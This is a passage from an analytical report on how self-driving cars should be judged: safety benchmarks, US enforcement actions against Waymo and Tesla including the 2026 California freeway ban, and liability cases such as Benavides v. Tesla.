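
The Law Commissions considered whether automated cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. The three levels apply differently to the Santa Monica collision. Under the first, the result depends on whether a careful driver would have slowed down. Under the second, it depends on who was to blame. Under the third, a single collision with minor injuries has little effect on the result, because that test compares whole fleets with whole populations of drivers.

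The average driver sometimes texts while driving, so the average is a low benchmark. It is also hard to calculate fairly. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest, so a robotaxi that stays on safe roads in good weather can beat the average without driving especially well. The safety charity RoSPA also warned the British government that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences.

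A fleet with a good overall safety record can also repeat the same dangerous mistake. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. The fleet is far safer than human drivers overall, but in each of those deaths the car did something a careful driver would not have done. A regulator that looked only at total deaths would miss a fault that the developer could probably fix.

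Participants in public workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport gave the British standard moderate support, and were more accepting once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Some found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. One suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, which others liked. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark that defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which gives testers an actual group of people to compare the car with.

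These workshops are a better use of public opinion than asking raters which clip they prefer. The participants discussed what standard should protect everyone on the road, and the transport secretary has to answer to Parliament for the result. With NIEON, Waymo itself chose the driver that its car had to beat. It set a demanding standard for attention, but choosing the benchmark also let it choose what to leave out. In the Santa Monica case, the benchmark left out the approach speed.

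### Should a machine that sees more owe more?

In the example with the child 8 metres ahead, a car at 17 mph that responds in half a second stops after 7.6 metres and misses her. If a software fault slows its response to 0.75 seconds, it hits her at 11 mph, the same speed at which the model driver would. A standard of equivalence to that driver would excuse the collision, although the car could have avoided it without the fault.

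Negligence law gives some support for asking more of a self-driving car than of a careful and competent human driver. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a person's above-average skill or knowledge as one of the circumstances in judging their care. A racing driver who could easily have steered round an obstacle isn't excused because less skilled drivers would have hit it. Hand's formula leads to a similar conclusion, because once a car has fast sensors on every side, using them properly adds almost no burden.

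The Act permits a higher standard than careful and competent driving, but the Department for Transport proposed equivalence to careful and competent drivers as the minimum. Developers had told it that nobody could define or measure "higher than careful and competent", and many of the behaviours that respondents suggested for the higher standard were already part of the lower one. A British standard stricter than the UN's could also delay cars that would save lives. Several respondents, however, thought the proposed level was unambitious for machines that never get tired.

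The government's argument is convincing for authorisation, when a regulator needs a test it can run. It is weaker after a crash, when investigators can use the car's recordings to work out what it could have done. The draft allows for that distinction, because its sixth principle is that a car should seek to minimise potential harm when a risk arises, and the principle does not limit that effort to what a human could manage.

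A machine that reacts faster than a careful driver is not necessarily better at anticipating hazards. A parent who sees a line of cars outside a school at half past eight knows that doors will soon open and children will get out, and slows down before there is anything to react to.

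## Tickets, investigations and permit limits in the United States

The United States has no national version of Britain's "careful and competent driver" test. Each state writes its own traffic code and decides which companies may operate driverless cars, while NHTSA looks for defects that pose an unreasonable risk. How a driverless car should drive therefore depends a good deal on how officials respond when one drives badly.

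### Who gets the ticket

In September 2025, police at a drink-driving checkpoint in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. California police write tickets for moving violations like this one to the driver, and nobody was in the driving seat. The department later joked that its citation books had no box for "robot". Parking tickets go to the vehicle's owner, so Waymo had been getting those for years.

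AB 1777, a 2024 California law, filled part of the gap. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer of the driving system. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets out the procedure in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous and asked for a priority review. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

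The notice carries no fine. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the DMV as saying it will investigate each notice and decide what the company has to fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. The company can contest the alleged violation, and under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 38752*).

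An earlier draft of Assembly Bill 1777 would have made manufacturers liable for every vehicle code violation and sent the cases to traffic court. The Judicial Council of California, which administers the state's courts, opposed it. In *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024* (2024), the council agreed that manufacturers should be accountable but called the traffic-court route "not operationally viable".

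A notice carries no fine, but a fine of a few hundred dollars, which may change one person's driving, would hardly affect Waymo's finances. A notice can instead prompt a software correction that changes how thousands of cars drive. Because every notice reaches the DMV, officials can also see when the same fault recurs. However, the company faces no penalty unless the DMV acts on the notice.

In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system has counted as the car's operator under traffic law since 2017, so police can cite the owner as they would a human driver. Companies needed no state approval to start a driverless service until a 2025 law changed that. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new requirements for licensing and emergency response plans.

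Arizona requires less. A company must give the state a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that its cars can obey the traffic laws and that the company may be cited if they don't. Police don't always use this power. In June 2024, a Phoenix officer stopped a Waymo that had been driving in an oncoming lane near roadworks, then let it go. The dispatch record included the note "unable to issue citation to computer", although the law allowed police to cite the company.

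| | California | Texas | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a moving violation | The manufacturer of the driving system | The owner of the driving system | The company operating the car |
| What police can issue | A notice without a fine | A citation | A citation |
| What a driverless service needs first | Testing and deployment permits | State authorisation | A written statement and a police interaction plan |

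Of the three, California is the most lenient about running a single red light but has the strictest permit rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to carry the public in ordinary-sized cars. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV can then limit the fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives.

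### Errors and habits in Waymo's parking tickets

Parking tickets give the best public count of Waymo's rule-breaking, because cities could issue them all along. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* summarises city records that The Wall Street Journal obtained. By July 2026, Waymo had received 83 tickets in Austin, worth $9,325. Sixty-four were for parking in tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking. (These add up to 86, presumably because some tickets fall under two headings.)

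San Francisco issues far more tickets. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets there in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 by mid-July 2026. The daily rate in 2026 was about 80% higher than the year before, but the fleet also grew, so the cars may not have been parking any worse. About a quarter of the tickets since January 2025 were for taking spaces meant for particular vehicles, such as tour buses, and 577 came from one stretch of kerb near Pier 39.

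A single ticket is usually consistent with a mistake, such as a misread sign or a restriction missing from the car's map, which an engineer who heard about it would correct. Repeated tickets make that explanation harder to believe. Waymo may not have known about the restriction near Pier 39 when the first ticket arrived, but it had ample opportunity to learn of it by the hundredth, and leaving the cars' behaviour there unchanged was then a decision. The 64 tow-away tickets in Austin are weaker evidence because they may come from many different streets, but they too look more like a pattern than bad luck.

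Waymo told reporters in 2025 that its cars sometimes deliberately stop for a short time in a commercial loading zone when the alternative is a busy main road or somewhere far from the passenger's destination. Many taxi drivers would do the same. A passenger would also rate a drop-off at the door above one round the corner, but it is a cyclist who has to swerve if the car stops in the bike lane. Training the cars on passengers' ratings alone would therefore probably get Waymo more tickets.

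Fines give robotaxi companies little financial reason to avoid illegal stops. San Francisco's tickets since the start of 2025 averaged about $115. If an illegal stop has a one in a hundred chance of a ticket, its expected cost is $1.15, which is less than a robotaxi could lose by circling the block for five minutes. Waymo told the Journal that it does not expect different treatment from other owners, and it pays its tickets. A human driver would probably be unable or unwilling to keep paying after several thousand tickets, but a company can treat them as a cost of doing business.

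The number of tickets is also a poor guide to danger. In January 2025, Austin police had a Waymo towed after it stopped partly across an active railway crossing. Nobody would design a car to stop there, and doing so was more dangerous than many of the 64 stops in tow-away zones.

### Red lights, school buses and ambulances

NHTSA doesn't write traffic tickets, but it can treat unlawful driving as a defect, as it did with Tesla's rolling stops. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included more than a dozen crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car ran a red light and crashed. Others described cars crossing into opposing lanes or turning the wrong way onto a road.

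Several red-light complaints concerned the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla told NHTSA that it had dealt with the problem there. Cars that repeatedly fail at one junction have probably misread its signals, whereas Tesla's engineers deliberately wrote the conditions for a rolling stop. Running a red light and rolling through a stop sign are both unlawful, and a driver can in principle prevent either by braking, so NHTSA is also examining whether drivers got enough warning to step in.

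By December 2025 NHTSA had counted 80 violations. After an extension, Tesla had until February 23, 2026 to answer the agency's questions. The investigation was then still a preliminary evaluation, the first of two stages that normally come before the agency asks for a recall.

The school bus cases moved faster. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta approached a bus from the side, stopped, then drove around the front of it and along its left side while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked the driveway its car was leaving, and that the car couldn't see the bus's flashing lights or stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

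Meanwhile, cameras on school buses in Austin were recording more violations. The school district had counted 19 by late November, and said that five of them happened after Waymo had told it about a software fix. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December, but the violations in Austin continued, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account of one case, a car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on.

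Federal investigations of Waymo's software were still underway when the company issued another recall in mid-2026, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

The rule against passing a school bus that has stopped for children protects those whom nobody has seen yet, so drivers must obey it even when they see no children. If a self-driving car stopped beside the bus, detected no children and then crept past, it might look careful on video, and raters who knew that no one was hurt could easily mark the pass as harmless.

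Robotaxis have also got in the way of emergency crews. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* that as many as five Waymos blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin. Stopping when the software cannot determine what to do is a sensible default on an ordinary street, but it may be the worst choice in front of an ambulance. A test that scores only the next five seconds of driving will not detect that a car remains stopped for half an hour.

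In 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to find ways to keep self-driving cars from interfering with first responders. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department's view that a car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". The request applied to the whole industry and did not have the force of a recall.

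California's rules are more specific. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official closing it. In October 2026, *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a new penalty for companies whose cars obstruct crews for more than 30 minutes. Companies still face no fine in California when their cars run red lights.

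### The November 2026 freeway ban

Waymo's problems on freeways began months before the ban. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's safety committee met on April 20 to review six recent events in Phoenix. In each, a car failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into a planned construction zone. More cars did the same in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Waymo paused freeway rides and resumed them in late July, after recalling about 4,000 cars over 13 such incidents and updating the software.

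Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. Within days, another Waymo came up behind California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco that were running a traffic break, holding back the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. The Waymo signalled and tried to pass. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

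These look like different kinds of mistake. In the Phoenix cases, the cars missed the signs altogether. On Interstate 280, the car evidently detected the vehicles in front but seems to have classified them as ordinary slow traffic rather than police holding back traffic. Overtaking slow traffic is lawful, and most passengers would want it, but overtaking police who are holding back traffic is unlawful and dangerous.

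On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any freeway in California. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the agency considered "recurring incursions" into construction zones an imminent hazard to the public and stressed that they had continued despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. The rides had been available in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that freeway testing continues with a trained specialist in the car.

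### What officials punish and what they leave alone

Driving past a closure sign and passing a school bus with its lights flashing both break the traffic code, but officials reserved their strongest measures for conduct they also considered dangerous.

| Conduct | How officials treated it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo parks in a tow-away zone | Rule breach | A parking ticket |
| A driverless car runs a red light in California | Rule breach | A notice without a fine |
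| Teslas run red lights or enter opposing lanes | Possible safety defect | A federal investigation |
| Waymos pass stopped school buses | Safety defect | A recall and two federal investigations |
| Waymos enter freeway construction zones | Safety defect and imminent hazard | A recall, then the freeway ban |
| Robotaxis block emergency crews | Danger to the public | A federal request for fixes and a Californian penalty |
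| Tesla's faster profiles exceed the speed limit | The driver's responsibility | NHTSA asked for information |

The last row is odd because NHTSA has mostly left speeding to the driver, even though the risk is large and Tesla's profiles exceed the limit by design. According to the estimates in the section on speeding, raising average freeway speed from 65 to 70 mph increases fatal crashes by about a third. The legal excuse is that a human supervises the car. Another reason may be that speeding is hard to notice on video. A bystander can film a robotaxi passing a school bus, but a car doing 72 mph among others doing 72 looks normal. If that is the reason, regulators are overlooking a risk that a panel of raters would also miss.

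Officials also take no action on much behaviour that is merely annoying. According to one complaint to the city of Austin, a Waymo kept anyone from entering or leaving a church's parking garage for more than five minutes during Sunday services. A considerate driver would have moved, but few police officers would think the delay worth a ticket.

### Does a good average record excuse the incursions?

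When the ban became public, Waymo could cite its own figures showing 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The 82% figure implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. It includes every injury crash involving a Waymo, regardless of fault.

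Independent researchers broadly agree. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) finds that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only the kinds of crashes people usually report to the police. The reduction was 81% for crashes with injuries, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but did slightly worse than people in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also warns that the federal system for collecting data on automated cars needs improvement.

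This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers on the streets where they mostly drive, but much weaker evidence about freeways. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets only. Waymo has offered the public freeway rides only since November 2025, with a break of about two months, and the 82% figure covers only the period through the end of June. The November incursions wouldn't have changed the figure anyway, because it counts only crashes with injuries and they caused no collisions.

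Waymo emphasises that nobody was hurt in the work-zone incursions. About 16 have been reported, counting the 13 in the recall and the three cars on Route 101. Even if none of them hurt anyone, the rule of thumb used earlier for rolling stops implies only that the chance of an injury is probably below about one in five per incursion, and that limit is too high to justify letting a car into a work zone.

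A good average could still outweigh the incursions in principle. Suppose the cars drive a million freeway miles a week, on roads where human drivers have 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and avoid 80% of those crashes. They would prevent about one fatal crash every five years. If they also entered construction zones 20 times a year, and one incursion in a hundred killed a worker, the incursions would cancel that benefit. The fatal-crash rate is the illustrative figure from the section on speeding, and the other inputs are invented. But the example shows that even a rare fault can matter, because fatal freeway crashes are also rare.

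Passengers also get most of the benefit of a safer ride, while the construction workers put at risk never chose to share their site with a robotaxi. Negligence law doesn't let a driver offset the risk to one group with the benefit to another. Years of safe driving are no defence to going through a closed ramp, just as a surgeon with an excellent survival rate is still negligent if she leaves a sponge in a patient. After the spring recall, Waymo also knew that its cars were prone to such incursions, which makes each later one easier to foresee and harder to excuse.

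Some safety officials think the public judges these cars too harshly. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices, said in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Streetsblog USA (2026) disagrees and says human drivers set a bar that is "way too low". The GHSA argument would be a good one against taking Waymo off the road altogether, since many of its passengers would go back to cars with human drivers and more of them would get hurt.

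California banned Waymo only from freeways, where the fault keeps recurring. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, where its record is best. The ban has a drawback, because a few passengers will take a human-driven car on the freeway instead. To get its permit back, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they will meet on a freeway. A lower overall crash rate would not meet that condition. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

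## How courts judge automated driving after a crash

A court has to decide who pays for one injury, rather than judge a whole fleet as a regulator can. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the best-known American verdict on automated driving, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla in August 2025 to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. The jurors did not have to decide whether a machine drove as a reasonable driver would.

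### The crash on Card Sound Road

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes how George McGee crashed his Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. Autopilot was on and limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

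The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert. The Model S hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

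At 62 mph a car covers 46 metres in 1.65 seconds. If McGee had looked up at the alert and braked with the same delay and force as Regulation 157's model driver, he would still have hit the Tahoe at about 44 mph. But a driver watching the road could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that takes 11 seconds to cover at that speed.

McGee accepted that driving safely was his job, and he knew the car would not stop for signs. He also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to avoid a parked car. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot.

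### What the jury judged

Benavides's family and Angulo went to trial claiming that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Both were strict product liability claims, which require plaintiffs to prove that a defect caused their injuries, but not that the maker was careless. Judge Beth Bloom had already rejected claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by the defence law firm WSHB.

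Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The second test resembles Hand's formula, applied to a design instead of a person's conduct. Under either test, jurors must judge a 2019 car by the technology of 2019.

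The plaintiffs said the Model S lacked three safeguards. Tesla (2025) responded to this claim in a motion to overturn the verdict, and the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla on appeal.

| Missing safeguard | The plaintiffs' case | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| A block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads | The manual said Autosteer was for highways, but it worked on Card Sound Road; Cadillac's system already had such a block | The driver decides where to use it and takes responsibility |
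| Better monitoring of the driver | Checking for hands on the wheel let McGee stay inattentive | Camera monitoring was not industry custom in 2019 |
| Braking for obstacles outside the lane | The car detected the Tahoe and drove into it | No 2019 car could do this, and it risks needless braking that causes rear-end crashes |

The plaintiffs' best argument was for the first safeguard. Tesla had written that drivers should not use Autosteer where pedestrians or cyclists might be present, another carmaker had shown that a block was feasible, and federal investigators had recommended one in 2017. The argument for the third safeguard was weaker because a car that brakes hard for everything beside the road is also dangerous.

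Judge Bloom let the claim about Tesla's warnings go to trial, although Tesla had a good defence in principle because McGee had never read the manual. The plaintiffs' expert had testified that the touchscreen manual was hard to use, and the dashboard displayed instructions to pay attention without mentioning the risk of death. The judge also noted that in Tesla's own surveys a significant number of consumers wrongly took the name "Autopilot" to mean that the car could drive itself. Those surveys are the closest thing in the case to rater data, and they helped the plaintiffs.

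McGee was legally the driver, so the jury judged Autopilot as a driver-assistance product, along with its warnings. A person who saw a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked car and kept going at 62 mph would be plainly negligent, but the jurors did not have to hold Autopilot to the standard for a human driver.

### The verdict and the appeal

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The plaintiffs' losses came to about $129 million, and Tesla owes a third of that. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides Tesla's third into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

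Being bystanders helped the plaintiffs. The Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's driver. In most states, a driver who bore 67% of the fault would collect nothing.

Tesla had won an earlier trial in California. Fasken's *California Jury Finds That Tesla's Autopilot Feature Not Responsible for Fatal Accident* (2023) reports that the plaintiffs sought $400 million and said Autopilot had suddenly swerved. The jurors had to decide whether the system had a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from its intended design. The Florida jurors, by contrast, could find against Tesla even if they accepted that Autopilot worked exactly as the company intended.

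Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Its main argument on liability is that McGee alone caused the crash. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that no change to Autopilot would have stopped him from accelerating. When she sent the case to trial, Judge Bloom reasoned that an injury can have several causes, and that there was evidence Autopilot had made drivers complacent. I find that persuasive for Tesla's failure to block Autopilot on that road, because a driver who has to steer for himself at 62 mph is less likely to search the floor for a phone, though some would anyway.

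The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Tesla says Florida law allows them only for reckless disregard for life comparable to manslaughter, and the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that nothing the company did was reprehensible. Florida also caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla wants the court to calculate the cap from its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the $200 million award to about $128 million. If the court used the full $129 million in compensation instead, the cap would be $387 million and the award would fall within it.

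Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the lower cap. It also reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025, after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August. A jury verdict sets no precedent, and even the Eleventh Circuit's reading of Florida law would not bind Florida's state courts.

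### One crash, several answers

A jury judges conduct in a negligence case and a product in a product liability case, so the same crash can lead to different results. Suppose a driverless taxi stops at a stop sign, then drives into low sun and hits a cyclist its cameras failed to detect. A careful human driver would have shaded her eyes and seen him.

| Legal route | What the cyclist must show | Likely result |
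|---|---|---|
| Negligence, judging the car as a driver | A reasonable driver would have seen him | He wins |
| Negligence by the developer | The company designed or tested the car carelessly | Depends on how it tested the car in low sun |
| Defect, by consumer expectations | The car was less safe than ordinary consumers expect | He probably wins |
| Defect, by risk and utility | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | He wins only if one existed, such as adding lidar at an acceptable cost |

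Courts do not always allow the consumer-expectations test. Axelrad (2026) describes *Harcourt v. Tesla*, in which a two-year-old climbed into a parked Model X with the key fob inside and drove it into the child's mother. A California appeal court refused to apply the test because the mother had not shown that the design fell below the minimum safety that ordinary consumers commonly assume. Few consumers have a settled idea of what a robotaxi's cameras can detect in low sun, so the cyclist's lawyers would probably want to prepare a risk-utility argument too.

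That argument requires experts. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a driver's claim that a faulty touchscreen had caused a crash, because she offered only her own testimony. Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026) reports the court's view that claims about complex vehicle software need expert evidence. Negligent driving is usually cheaper to prove, because jurors don't need an expert to tell them that a driver should look out for cyclists.

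Suppose the taxi rolled through the stop sign because its developer allowed rolling stops under conditions like the seven Tesla used. In a negligence claim, the traffic violation could raise a presumption of negligence against whoever counts as the driver, and the developer's reasons would hardly matter. In a design-defect claim, the written conditions would prove that the car did what its engineers wanted, and a full stop is an obvious alternative design that adds about two seconds. Those conditions would also be the developer's best evidence that it had thought about safety.

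Courts make allowances for someone who has half a second to choose, but the developer could not easily claim the same allowance, because engineers who approve rolling stops have months to decide. *The Reasonable Robot Standard* (Emmons, 2020), an article calling for federal rules on ethical programming, contrasts a driver's momentary judgement with a response that programmers fix in advance.

Ratings could help either side. If a panel preferred the rolling stop, the developer could use that in a negligence case much as it would use industry custom. The ratings seem more relevant to consumer expectations, but a rater who calls a ride smooth has not said how safe she expects it to be. The panel also leaves out the cyclist's expectations. Under the risk-utility test, the ratings might hurt the developer. A score sheet like Waymo's would show that the company knew the manoeuvre was unlawful.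 If the raters had scored a full stop in the same scene, it would also show that a lawful alternative was available.

### Settlements and a guilty plea

*Nilsson v. General Motors* was the clearest attempt to have a court judge a car as a driver. In December 2017, a Chevrolet Bolt that GM's Cruise division was testing in San Francisco began to change lanes, moved back and collided with Oscar Nilsson's motorcycle. Nilsson alleged that the car itself had driven negligently. GM accepted in its answer that the car had to use reasonable care, but denied that it was at fault. The parties settled in 2018, before any court had considered what that duty meant for a machine.

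In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that its design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Uber soon settled with her family. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had a television show streaming on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The prosecution concerned only Vasquez's inattention and not the software's design, although a human driver who made no allowance for jaywalkers would be careless.

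In October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A careful driver who had just hit someone would find out where the person was before moving. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million. It later admitted to submitting a false report about the crash to regulators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, but that case concerned the report rather than the car's driving.

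No well-known ruling from 2025 or 2026 establishes how courts should judge a driverless car's driving. Settlements give injured people money sooner, and they let companies avoid a ruling that other victims could use. So developers still have little case law to guide their designs.

### Treating the computer as a driver

The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman want legislators to give a "computer driver" the same duty of care as a human driver. If the computer drove less carefully than a competent person would have, the manufacturer would be liable. The cyclist hit in low sun would not have to find a flaw in the software or propose a better design.

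Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Computational Foreseeability* that human standards are vague and fit machines badly. A computer may predict other vehicles' movements better than a person during a fast manoeuvre, but may be worse at noticing that a cyclist is trying to make eye contact. Better prediction is a reason to hold the computer to a higher standard, as negligence law already does with people who have special skill. Trouble reading cyclists is a weak reason to lower it, because a driver who can't tell what a cyclist intends can slow down.

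In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the law professor Ryan Abbott proposes that once a manufacturer proves its system safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the system's accidents by negligence instead of strict liability. He expects lighter liability to encourage companies to replace dangerous human drivers. Under his proposal, courts would eventually hold people to the computer's standard too, so someone who caused a crash that a typical automated car would have avoided would be negligent.

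The main objection is that this could leave some victims without compensation so that others benefit from safer roads. A system that is safer than people on average can still have a defect that injures someone, even when neither the system nor its maker was careless. Abbott's incentive may also be weaker than it seems. A design-defect claim under the risk-utility test already resembles a negligence claim and costs more to prove, so manufacturers might gain little from the change. Under his later standard, human drivers could have to pay damages for reacting at a normal human speed.

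### Calculating what was foreseeable

Kraus and colleagues want to use a calculation instead of a comparison with humans. They begin with a library of standards for a "reasonable" automated vehicle. An expert builds a set of scenarios, such as lane changes in different weather, and a second expert checks whether the car's behaviour in each is reasonable. They revise the set until the second expert is satisfied.

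After a crash, the method applies Hand's formula. The burden B is the difference between the reward the real car expected from its plan and the reward a reasonable car would have expected from its own. If B is less than P × L, the probability of harm times the size of the loss, the accident counts as reasonably foreseeable and the car's choice as unacceptable.

In one example, a ball rolls into the road, a child follows it, and the car hits the child. The cost of each outcome comes from the National Safety Council, which puts a death at $1,869,000 and a serious injury at $162,000. The other inputs are illustrative.

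| | Speeding on a quiet street | Within the limit on a busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Point at which they calculate | 3 seconds before the crash | 2 seconds before |
| Chance of death | 60% | 45% |
| Chance of serious injury | 25% | 15% |
| Expected loss, P × L | $1,162,965 | $868,190 |
| Burden of stopping abruptly | $28,000 | $1,878,000 |
| Result | Foreseeable | Unforeseeable |

The highway result depends on an unlikely assumption. The burden appears to include the full cost of a passenger's death when the vehicle behind hits the stopped car, although most rear-end collisions aren't fatal. If such a collision had less than about a 46% chance of killing someone, the burden would fall below the expected loss and the result would change to foreseeable.

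Because the method uses rewards, its result also depends on how the developer trained the car. If the reward came from raters who dislike delay and hard braking, stopping for the child would count as more burdensome, and the calculation would be more likely to excuse the crash. Kraus and colleagues say experts must put rewards and losses on a common scale, but don't yet have a way to do it. Courts judge a precaution by its burden on society, so they should give a developer's reward function no special authority.

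The method also has a legal problem, because Hand asked whether someone should have taken a precaution, and foreseeability is only one part of that question. A child running onto a highway may be foreseeable, but if stopping would cause a worse crash, the car may be blameless because it had no safer option. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that experts may disagree about what is reasonable and that there is no agreed set of correct answers to test the method against. At present, the method is better suited to showing which assumptions a dispute depends on than to deciding the dispute.

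### The European Union's new test

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, expressly including software, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. According to the preamble, the expected safety is what the public at large is entitled to expect, whatever a particular buyer thinks. For a self-driving car, that public includes cyclists on side roads as well as passengers, who may like the car to roll through stop signs.

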